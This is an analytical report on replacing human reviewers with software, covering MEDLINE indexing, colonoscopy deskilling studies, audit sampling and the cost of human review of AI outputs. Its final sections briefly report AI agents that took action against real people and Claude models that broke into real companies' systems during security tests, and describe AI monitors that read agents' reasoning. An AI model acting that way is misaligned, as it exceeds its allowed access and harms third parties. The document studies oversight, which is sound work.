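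*The NLM Indexing Initiative's Medical Text Indexer* (Aronson, Mork and colleagues, 2004) reports on the same experiment, so there was no second one in 2004. It also shows that Giustini and colleagues misdescribe the figures of 37% and 53%, which they give as the shares of indexers who found the suggestions fully or partially helpful. The figures are the shares of articles whose purpose the suggestions fully or partially covered. The ten volunteers' ratings of the list's helpfulness ranged from 0 to 10, the full scale, and averaged 5.4.

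In the summer of 2007 the library surveyed all its indexers about the software. Ruiz and Aronson's *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System* reports survey answers from 48 of the 127 indexers contacted and interviews with seven. Giustini and colleagues report that less experienced indexers relied on the software more heavily. This fits automation bias, but it could also be sensible, because a novice knows fewer of the headings and so gains more from the software's list. Some experienced indexers ignored the list or used it only to check that they hadn't missed a major topic. A survey can't show whether the novices accepted more wrong labels.

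### Good suggestions or weak checking

Indexers consulted the software's suggestions for about 20% of articles by 2003 and 62% by 2014, and they eventually used 70–80% of the ten highest-ranked suggestions. The software was improving over the same period, so we can't tell from these figures whether indexers were also becoming less critical.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and accepts only those 80. Another reviewer, with worse software, sees 100 suggestions, of which 60 are right, and accepts those 60 along with 20 of the wrong ones. Uptake is 80% for both, but the first reviewer publishes no wrong labels, while a quarter of the labels the second publishes are wrong.

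The library could tell the two apart by planting wrong labels among the suggestions, counting how many the reviewers accept, and removing those before publication. The first reviewer would accept none and the second about half, so 100 planted errors would easily reveal the difference. The errors have to resemble the software's real ones. Anyone would reject *Football* on an article about cancer, but a hurried reviewer might well accept *Copper* on one that keeps mentioning "CU". Planting errors tests only whether reviewers delete wrong labels. To test whether they add missing ones, the library would have to hold back some correct suggestions.

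In blind re-indexing, a second group of indexers labels the same articles without seeing any suggestions. Some labels will appear only in the records of indexers who saw suggestions. These could be useful labels they would otherwise have missed or errors that the suggestions encouraged, so judges who don't know where each label came from have to rate them. The Finnish test of 2019 came close to this design and found that untrained people with suggestions scored below people without them. It is the best evidence of automation bias in libraries, though the two groups may have differed in ability.

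High acceptance can also result from policy. A MEDLINE curator who let a doubtful label stand may have been following instructions.

### Staffing and training at the libraries

Giustini and colleagues list the cost of training and retraining indexers among the reasons for automating MEDLINE, so reducing training was partly the aim. The library now depends on curators who learned the work by indexing whole articles, much as the first generation of operators Bainbridge described depended on what they had learned from doing the work by hand.

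Employees of the German National Library told Mergel and colleagues that librarians now do less of the intellectual work of cataloguing and more work with data, that their training has to change, and that fewer people are entering the profession. One saw automation as a way to manage with fewer staff. The library's indexers still label printed books from the regular trade, which keeps some of them in practice. By contrast, the students at the University of Jyväskylä who check suggestions for their own theses have probably never indexed anything without such help.

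None of these libraries appears to have published a comparison of its indexers' unaided skill before and after automation. The National Library of Medicine could still make one by asking its curators to index several hundred articles from 2017 from the full text. Judges who don't know which labels are which could then compare the curators' labels with those that indexers chose at the time. At the old rate of $9.40 an article, indexing 500 articles would cost about $4,700, plus the judges' time. The library should compare the same people where it can, because the result would be harder to interpret if the best indexers had left or if only the best had been kept as curators.

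### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

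Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change:

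| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

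Other things had changed as well. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work could have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

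Another reason for caution is that detection was about three points lower than before even on days when the software was on (bottom row of the table). A change in patients or workload would lower detection whether the software was on or off. Dependence on the software could also explain the drop, but only if the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for.

The rate also fell unevenly, by 12.1 points at the centre that started with the highest rate (39.7%) and by less than one point at the centre that started with the lowest. The researchers note that unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average by chance. This could explain why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest, but it explains the fall across all four less well, because nobody had picked them for their high rates.

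Even if the software caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without the software. That would be a change in attention, which might recover quickly. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per examination in both periods, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to be sure.

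### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that if software reliably points out growths, doctors may put less effort into searching each image and more into bringing the whole bowel wall into view. They argued that this shift is harmful only if hospitals let the old skill disappear, and recommended regular practice with the software off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test them.

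Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
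| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with a fall of up to about five points, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

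Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may occur only while doctors alternate between working with and without the software, as the Polish doctors did, and then wear off. Their experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on, perhaps because some disliked it and paid it little attention. People who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, and that would include the indexers who ignored MEDLINE's suggestions. The measure also leaves out small growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

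A Japanese study fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital for three years. Half of the rooms had the software, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland. Their detection without it did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods for a definite conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

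### Accountants and programmers

Indexing differs from colonoscopy, where a doctor has to notice something as it passes on a screen. An indexer can reread the article and look up the rules, which may make lost skills easier to recover. Accounting is probably a closer match. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was ordinary software, so this kind of loss doesn't require AI.

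Most of the evidence on missing successors is about learning. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo also reports, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The trial covered one task and tested people straight afterwards, so it can't show how good they would be after a year of such work. But it suggests that doing a task with an assistant is a poor way to train people who will later check its work.

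In classification, the equivalent would be a new curator who has only ever corrected the software's labels. This curator would see the labels the software chose but get little practice at reading an article and deciding what it is about. That lack of practice matters most for missing labels, the more common fault in both MEDLINE and the German National Library.

### Weak reviewers and the decision to remove them

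An organisation usually decides whether to remove reviewers by comparing the software with its current reviewers. If working with the software has weakened their skills, the comparison favours the software. In Poland, the detection rate with the software was 2.9 points higher than without it in the same months, although chance could explain a gap of that size. But it was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before the software arrived.

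Budzyń and colleagues argue that this may have inflated the benefits found in earlier randomised trials, where doctors often worked both with and without the software. A study of US veterans' hospitals avoids the problem by comparing randomly selected hospitals that were given the devices with hospitals that had none (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The 4.9-point difference between these changes can't come from doctors at the comparison hospitals growing dependent on a device they didn't have. So the software can bring a real gain, even if some trials have exaggerated it.

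The same bias can affect a test of routine review. If reviewers catch few errors because they have spent years accepting good suggestions, ending review will lower quality only slightly. A manager may then conclude that reviewers are no longer needed, even though hiding the suggestions or giving reviewers more time might have made their checks useful again.

Measuring people's skill before they start working with the software avoids this problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its software with codes that people had assigned in 2011, three years before automatic coding began. The National Library of Medicine, however, tested its neural network against labels from 2017 to 2022, when its indexers had already been using suggestions for at least fifteen years.

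Removing reviewers also makes it harder to bring back human review later. Suppose a library stops training indexers and 8% of those it has leave each year. After eight years, about half will be gone, and those who remain will have had little practice. The software may fail for a reason that also makes indexing harder, such as a new disease or a revised vocabulary, so the people who take over from it would need to be at least as skilled as the original reviewers.

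Sometimes an old skill is no longer needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade said he used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. Indexing by hand could also become unnecessary if software could learn new headings without human examples, which MEDLINE's network could not do in 2024, and if other software could reliably find its mistakes.

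## The monitoring kept after routine review ended

The organisations that ended routine review still had people check part of the software's output. In February 2024 Alex Sticco, who led the work on MEDLINE's neural network, told users of the National Library of Medicine that staff found the network's errors through feedback from curators, reports from the public, and tests on articles that people had already indexed. The curators see some records chosen for their importance and others drawn at random. The ZBW, the German economics library, also uses software to estimate each record's quality.

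| Form of monitoring | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Selective review by topic | Wrong labels in the chosen records | Errors in all other records |
| Routing by estimated confidence | Errors in records that look doubtful | Errors in records that look sound |
| Audit sample | Common errors of any kind, and changes in the error rate | Errors in rare labels |
| Fixed test set | Harm from a change to the software | Harm from changes in documents or vocabulary |
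| User reports | Conspicuous errors, especially repeated ones | Most missing labels |

### Selective review at MEDLINE

Curators usually finish any review of a new MEDLINE article within two weeks. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin in April 2024, they would review roughly one third of automated articles. The library picks these articles because mistakes in them would affect many searches, not because their labels look doubtful.

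Sticco explained how records are selected in June 2024, in another question session at the National Library of Medicine. A program puts a record into a "bucket" if the software, or the publisher who submitted the article, has given it one of certain labels. The buckets include systematic reviews, meta-analyses and clinical trials, and curators also look at the check tags on these records. Another bucket holds records with new headings that staff fear the software may misuse.

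The selection therefore depends partly on the labels the curators are supposed to check. Suppose 1,000 new articles report clinical trials. The software labels 900 of them as trials, wrongly labels 50 other articles as trials, and the publishers add no labels. Curators open the 950 labeled records and delete the 50 wrong labels. Precision rises from 95% to 100%, but recall stays at 90% because no curator opens the 100 trials the software missed.

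Curators will see some of those 100 because of publishers' labels, and may see others through another bucket, such as the one for genes and proteins. The problem is probably worse for new headings. Curators can see where the software has misused *Cognitive Enhancement*, but not where it has wrongly omitted it. The library could reduce the gap by also selecting records that have words such as "randomised" in the abstract but lack the matching label.

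### The 2026 changelog

PubMed shows only a record's current labels. If a curator changes them, the record gets a new modification date but no note of what changed. Two Canadian librarians, Emma Garlock and Alexandre Amar-Zifkin, built a public log of these changes, which they presented in *Characterizing curation*. They downloaded all 25,439 records added to PubMed over five days, and have kept downloading the same records since, using a script to compare the versions.

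| Change in indexing method | Records | Share of the 25,439 | Records with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated to curated | 1,084 | 4.3% | 23% |
| Automated to human | 110 | 0.4% | 100% |

The 4.3% is far below the library's one third, but the two figures have different denominators. The one third is a share of the articles that software indexed, while the 25,439 records also include articles from outside MEDLINE, which get no full indexing. MEDLINE makes up about 84% of PubMed, according to the National Library of Medicine. If the same was true of these records, the 1,084 would be 5.1% of those in MEDLINE, so the different denominators explain little of the gap.

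The way the log counts curated records may matter more. It includes a record only if the record was automated in one download and curated in a later one. It therefore misses records that a curator finished before the first download. It also misses records that had no labels in one download and were already curated by the next, which is possible because software labels articles within a day. Finally, it leaves out records that curators had not yet reached.

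The one-third figure was also a plan from 2024. The library may have cut back since then, but the log doesn't show whether it has. Anyone could make a better comparison using the searches by indexing method that the National Library of Medicine has offered since February 2023. They could take one week's MEDLINE articles, wait two months, and calculate what share of the machine-indexed ones had become curated.

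The 23% is easier to interpret. Curators changed about 250 of the 1,084 curated records in the log. Giustini and colleagues write that about one third of records still need human curation to correct inaccuracies and missed concepts, but one third is the share the library planned to check, and curators left most of the records they checked unchanged. The unchanged 77% were not necessarily free of errors, because curators leave doubtful labels in place and add few missing ones.

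### Tests on old articles

A fixed test set is a good way to check a change to the software because the articles stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the new version. An average score can hide a loss in one category of labels. Sticco said that the library had spent much of the time before the neural network's release making sure it did no worse than the old software on particular categories, or that any loss was worth the gain elsewhere.

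Repeating a test on the same articles can't show that unchanged software is getting worse at classifying new ones. A network that scores 74% on a set of articles in 2024 will still score 74% on that set in 2034, even if it does badly on articles published in 2034.

To detect a decline, the library would have to keep adding recent articles that people have labelled. Jim Mork, who developed the rule-based software, said at a National Library of Medicine question session in September 2022 that his team drew its training and test articles from the previous five to ten years of human indexing. After April 2032, even a ten-year window will contain very few articles indexed by people.

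### Reports from users

Susan Schmidt said in the same session that the library received about eight reports a month of possible indexing errors. In August 2022 it indexed 85,000 articles and received 14 reports, 11 of which concerned automated indexing.

Earlier figures from Schmidt suggested roughly 120,000 wrong labels and 147 reports since the start of 2021, or about one report for every 800 wrong labels. At that rate, a fault that mislabelled 100 articles would have a 12% chance of prompting any report, and one that mislabelled 2,000 would have a 92% chance. These figures are rough, and people probably report an absurd label more readily than a merely unsuitable one.

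One report can still lead to many corrections. For example, after feedback from librarians, the phrase "sex assigned at birth" no longer triggers the label *Infant*.

Users seldom notice missing labels, but someone who runs the same search every week may see that expected articles have stopped appearing. Niki Baumann, a librarian who had automated searches for surgery, thought there was a problem with the indexing of surgical articles and raised it on a Canadian mailing list. Amar-Zifkin (2023) replied in *Recent surgery articles not being indexed as surgery-related in Medline*. The library's count of reports would include Baumann's concern only if someone also wrote to the help desk.

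Like the number of YouTube appeals, the number of reports depends on both how many errors there are and how many people notice and report them. If the library normally gets eight reports a month, it would get 14 or more by chance about once every two and a half years. The 14 reports in August 2022 could therefore have been due to chance, worse labels, or more users knowing that software now did the indexing.

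### How qualle estimates the quality of a record

To find records with missing labels, the ZBW uses a program called qualle, which Toepfer and Seifert designed to estimate the recall of a whole record. In their experiments it worked only from titles, in four steps:

1. A classifier assigns labels to the title and gives each one a confidence score.
2. A second model predicts how many labels a human indexer would assign in each of seven broad categories, such as geographic names.
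3. The program compares these predictions with the number of labels the classifier assigned. It also records the length of the title, the words it contains, how many of them were absent from the training data, and summaries of the confidence scores.
4. A third model turns all of this into an estimate of recall. It has learned to do so from records with human labels, for which the true recall is known.

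If a title mentions "three European countries", the second model predicts about three country labels, but the classifier can't identify which countries the author studied. In Toepfer and Seifert's example, the record has 2.7 fewer geographic labels than predicted. The estimate of recall should therefore be low, even though the classifier gives another label, *Low-interest-rate policy*, a confidence of 98%.

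The library then sets a threshold and publishes the machine's labels for any record whose estimated recall is above it. For other records, it can withhold the labels or send the publication to an indexer. The ZBW has used qualle in its live service since 2022. That year, Kasprzik described sending low-scoring publications to people as a future step. The ZBW now says that the program's purpose is to direct each document to machine or human indexing, whichever suits it better, but it does not say how many go to people.

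The number of indexers limits how high the threshold can be. According to Kasprzik's talk, the ZBW takes in more than 100,000 publications a year, and its indexers can label about 35,000. If a fifth of the other 65,000 fell below the threshold, indexers would have another 13,000 publications to label, more than a third of their capacity.

Toepfer and Seifert tested the program on about 400,000 economics records. The correlation between estimated and true recall was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect, so the estimates accounted for about 42% of the variation in true recall between records. The mean squared error was 0.042, which means a typical estimate was wrong by about 20 percentage points. A record with an estimated recall of 40% could easily have a true recall of 20% or 60%. The program is therefore useful for sorting thousands of records into better and worse groups, but not for judging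 one record.

The expected number of labels was the most useful clue. The correlation was 0.64 with this clue alone and 0.53 without it. More data helped only a little, since the correlation was already 0.60 with 20,000 records.

When Toepfer and Seifert kept only records with an estimated recall of at least 30%, average recall was 44% higher than for the whole collection, and precision did not fall. On the smallest of their economics collections, a relative gain of that size would raise average recall from 33% to about 47%. The records that passed would still lack, on average, more than half of the labels an indexer had chosen. The average rises because poor records are left out, while the labels on the other records stay the same.

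These results may be better than the ZBW could expect on new subjects. Toepfer and Seifert split each collection at random, so the test records resembled the training records. They designed the program partly to spot unfamiliar subjects, but this experiment didn't test whether it could. The ZBW has also replaced the classifier since 2018, so the correlation may have changed.

In addition to its filters and yearly expert reviews, the ZBW has its indexers rate the software's suggestions in their daily work.

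### Why checking doubtful records is not enough

If people check only the records that look doubtful, they learn nothing about the others. Let *w* be the share of records that look doubtful, *L* the error rate among them, and *H* the error rate among the rest. The overall error rate is:

*wL* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The reviewers' work measures *w* and *L* but not *H*. Suppose software labels 10,000 records, is unsure of 1,000, and gets 400 of those wrong. The two rows below differ only in how often it is wrong when it is confident:

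| Error rate among confident records | Errors that reviewers find | Errors they never see | Overall error rate before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 90 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 400 | 900 | 13.0% |

The reviewers would find and correct the same 400 errors in both cases, but the library would still publish 90 faulty records in the first case and 900 in the second. If a new fault caused high-confidence errors, the reviewers' figures would not change.

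High scores can be misleading, as they were at MEDLINE. Human indexers used to mark three to five labels as an article's main topics. After automation, the software usually marked the labels with the highest scores. Sticco said in November 2024 that these were often not the main topics, because the network gave its highest scores to common labels and to organisms. The scores measured how likely a label was to belong on the article, but the library had used them to judge importance. It planned to release a version in early 2025 that was trained to choose main topics better.

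### How many records an audit sample needs

To measure the overall error rate, an organisation has to check some records that nobody had reason to doubt. A random sample of 300 is enough to rule out a high rate. If 1% of all records were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 records are sound, the organisation can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of all records are faulty.

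In the example above, if 300 records were drawn from the confident group and none were faulty, the upper limit would be about 1% for *H* and about 4.9% for the overall rate. If three of the 300 were faulty, the upper limit for *H* would be about 2.6%.

Detecting a change takes many more records. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether the share of faulty records has risen from 5% to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't real, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of records it needs in each period is approximately:

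*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,050

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 300 records in each period, the organisation would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,100 records in each period.

These are numbers of records, not labels. If each record has 13 labels, 100 records contain 1,300 labels, but one misread abbreviation can make several labels in the same record wrong. If errors in the same record have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,300 labels provide as much information as about 590 independent ones.

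MEDLINE's random sample in 2022 was large enough that the library could have detected a rise from 5% to 6% between one month and the next, since a tenth of the 85,000 articles indexed that August is 8,500. But the 94% precision and 86% recall that Schmidt reported came from about 20,000 records checked between March and August, while a tenth of six months' output at the August rate would be about 51,000. The 20,000 also included every article from certain journals, so they were not a purely random sample.

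With 20,000 records, chance would move either figure by less than half a point. The larger problem was that the curators started from the software's list and used only the title and abstract, and a bigger sample would not have fixed that. The library says it still reviews random sets of records, but does not report their size or the results.

An audit can be inexpensive. At the 2016 cost of $9.40 an article, it would take about $9,900 to have people index 1,050 articles from the full text without seeing the software's labels. Outsiders can also run one, and Amar-Zifkin and Landry intend to make the web form for their planned check freely available.

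### Rare labels need separate samples

A label that belongs on one document in a thousand will appear on average once in a random sample of 1,000, and there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. The sample could show that the software is accurate overall without showing whether it applies this label correctly.

The label Wilson studied, *Malus* (apple trees), is rarer still. Software gave it to 440 of the unreviewed records published in 2023, or about one in 2,900 of the articles added to MEDLINE that year, and was wrong in 22 of them. A random 10% of the year's articles would have contained only about 44 of these records and two of the errors. Wilson found far more by retrieving every automated record with the label.

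But retrieving records by label can't reveal missing labels. The rule-based software never assigned the heading for intersex people, so a sample of records with that heading would have been empty. To find missing labels, someone has to search titles and abstracts for words that suggest the subject, then check the matching records that lack the label.

No library could do this for every heading. MeSH has about 31,000, and checking 300 records for each would mean reviewing more than nine million. The library could concentrate on headings that are new, are searched often, or have caused problems before. It could also draw one sample from all records with a rare heading, to measure how well the software does on rare headings as a group.

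### No threshold for action

In February 2024 the National Library of Medicine had no threshold at which falling performance would prompt corrective action because, as Sticco put it, "we don't anticipate performance declining over time". In 2022, however, Schmidt had said that the library was preparing new sets of human-indexed articles for retraining, to maintain performance over the long term. This suggests at least some staff expected performance to suffer without the new articles.

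The Associated Press did set a threshold of at least 85% precision and recall for every label. For MEDLINE, the library could check 1,050 random records every quarter, compare them with a baseline of 5% faulty records, and investigate any statistically significant rise. If nothing had changed, the test would still signal a rise about once every 40 quarters, so the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be roughly 40%. Drawing a second sample after each alarm, and acting only if it also showed a rise, would reduce that chance to about 1%. The library would be slower to notice a real rise, but a lasting one would probably show up again the next quarter.

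The library would also have to decide in advance what to do if the error rate passed the threshold. If the errors were concentrated in one subject, it could send articles on that subject to curators while people labelled new examples for retraining. If they were spread across the whole database, it would need more indexers or have to keep publishing the labels while its developers looked for the cause.

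## Phasing out human review of AI outputs

Most of the organisations described so far removed their reviewers without first measuring what those reviewers contributed. An organisation that still has people checking an AI model's work can measure their contribution now and use the result to decide which checks to stop.

### When a check is worth its cost

Review is worth paying for when the errors caught, times their cost, minus the correct outputs spoiled, times their cost, come to more than the cost of checking. As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. If a wrong output costs *L*, a spoiled one costs *M* and a check costs *k*, the rule is to keep review when:

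*ecL* − (1 − *e*)*sM* > *k*

Suppose two categories of output differ only in their error rates, which are 5% and 20%. In both, reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. An uncaught error or one introduced by a reviewer costs $100, and checking an output costs $10.

| Average per output | 5% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | −$0.95 | −$0.80 |
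| Cost of checking | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| Net result of review | −$7.95 | +$1.20 |

Only the second category should keep its reviewers. In the first, even a perfect reviewer would save just $5 per output. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 18%.

Review in the second category saves only slightly more than it costs. If the catch rate fell below 54%, review there would lose money too. The result depends just as much on the cost of an error, which is usually a guess. If each error cost $500, review would be worth keeping in both categories.

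Checking every output may also be the wrong comparison. Suppose the half of the second category with the lowest model confidence scores contains 80% of the errors. Among 1,000 outputs, reviewing only the 500 low-confidence ones gains $4,260, while reviewing all of them gains $1,200, because checking the other 500 costs more than it saves.

The rule covers only the correction of individual errors. Reviewers also supply training examples, maintain their own skill and notice systematic faults. An organisation that ends routine review has to find other ways to do these things.

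### A staged withdrawal

In the first stage, blind parallel review, judges spend a few weeks comparing a random sample of outputs before and after review, without knowing which version is which. Their judgments are used to estimate *e*, *c* and *s* for each category. The catch rate is the hardest to estimate precisely. A thousand outputs with a 5% error rate contain only 50 errors, so a measured catch rate of 60% could be off by 14 percentage points either way. Planting realistic errors in the outputs reduces this uncertainty and takes less work than judging thousands more.

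Next, the organisation stops reviewing one category, where errors do little harm and are easy to undo, and changes nothing else. YouTube reduced review and loosened its removal threshold in the same month, so nobody can separate the two effects. It also helps to keep reviewing a random tenth of the category for a while. If quality falls in both the reviewed and unreviewed parts, the cause is the model or the material. If it falls only in the unreviewed part, the cause is the missing review.

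Audit sampling then continues for as long as the model is in use. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 8% requires checking about 1,050 outputs in each period, which costs $10,500 at $10 a check. Ending review of the first category saves $7.95 an output, so the saving exceeds the cost of the audit once the category produces more than about 1,300 outputs per period. But a proper audit check takes longer than a quick review, and at $30 a check the category would need to produce nearly 4,000. A smaller category might as well keep its reviewers or accept a rougher audit.

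How often an organisation should audit depends on how often the model changes. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026. A quarterly sample could mix outputs from all four and hide a bad version. The organisation should treat a new model as new software and repeat the blind comparison before exempting it from review, even if the previous model was exempt.

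Before it stops reviewing, the organisation also needs to write down the error rate at which it will resume. In the example, the cost rule sets this rate at 18%, and about 90 outputs are enough to distinguish 18% from 5%. A smaller rise should prompt an investigation, since its cause may still be getting worse.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, applied a rule of this kind to its own work after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a redesign of the tests. It resumed most testing about two months later. AISI set these conditions after the incident, but most organisations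 could set theirs in advance.

The cheapest way to keep people able to resume review is to have them classify part of the audit sample from scratch, without seeing the model's output. This also keeps the threshold from rising as reviewers lose skill. If lack of practice cut their catch rate from 60% to 40%, the break-even error rate would rise from 18% to 27%, and the organisation would tolerate 50% more errors while still following its own rule correctly.

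### Who checks AI work now

AI does more of the work people used to do in programming than in any other field, and companies mostly still have people review the code it writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review this code. The AI share was 25% in October 2024. MEDLINE had the same arrangement for its software-first journals, on a far smaller scale.

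Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often people review the code. A developer can steer a task without inspecting the result, and someone may review the other 12%, which the model wrote without help. To apply the break-even rule, Google would need to know the share of changes in which a reviewer found a real fault, and what those faults would have cost.

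In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Six months is a short time to learn how to supervise a new kind of work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. It also proposed publishing measures of how well people and software oversee its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Those measures are more directly relevant to whether people could stop checking the agents' work.

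Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Expertise therefore still helps, but the expertise that helps may be in giving instructions, which is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's code.

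AI models still make enough errors on whole tasks that their work needs checking. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to a November 2026 result listed in its *Our latest work*.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a program can replace human review almost entirely. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the proof to know it is valid.

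*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed errors, most of them minor, that human reviewers had let through in the published arguments.

The same method works for programs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Before that, people had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

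Such a checker catches every invalid step and needs only computer time. It cannot check whether the proved statement is the one somebody needed. For example, one of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs or programs with several threads. A person therefore still has to read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

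A proof checker cannot verify subject indexing, because no formal definition determines whether an article is about overdiagnosis or only mentions it. Most reports, summaries and recommendations that AI models write also lack a formal standard of correctness.

### AI reviewers and the errors they share

Where no proof is possible, organisations increasingly have another AI model do the checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning text, the notes a model writes while it works. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the monitor can block an action or call in a person. Calling in a person amounts to selective review in which software chooses the cases.

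AI reviewers can find things that people miss. Tokenfeed, summarising figures from Anthropic, reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human code reviewers missed, but Anthropic's staff still do the reviewing.

That figure supports adding an AI reviewer but is little evidence for or against removing the human one. Suppose people catch 60 of 100 problems and Claude would catch 13 of the remaining 40, for a total of 73. How many Claude would catch alone depends on how many of the first 60 it would also find. If Claude would find 30 of those, ending human review lowers the total to 43. If it would find 55, the total falls only to 68, and the human reviewers may not be worth their cost. Anthropic could measure this overlap by running Claude on changes in which people had already found problems.

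Volume is the best argument for AI reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched the records of its tests and training after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. An AI agent first looked through roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set later, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading all 481 million at one minute each would have taken a person more than 4,500 working years.

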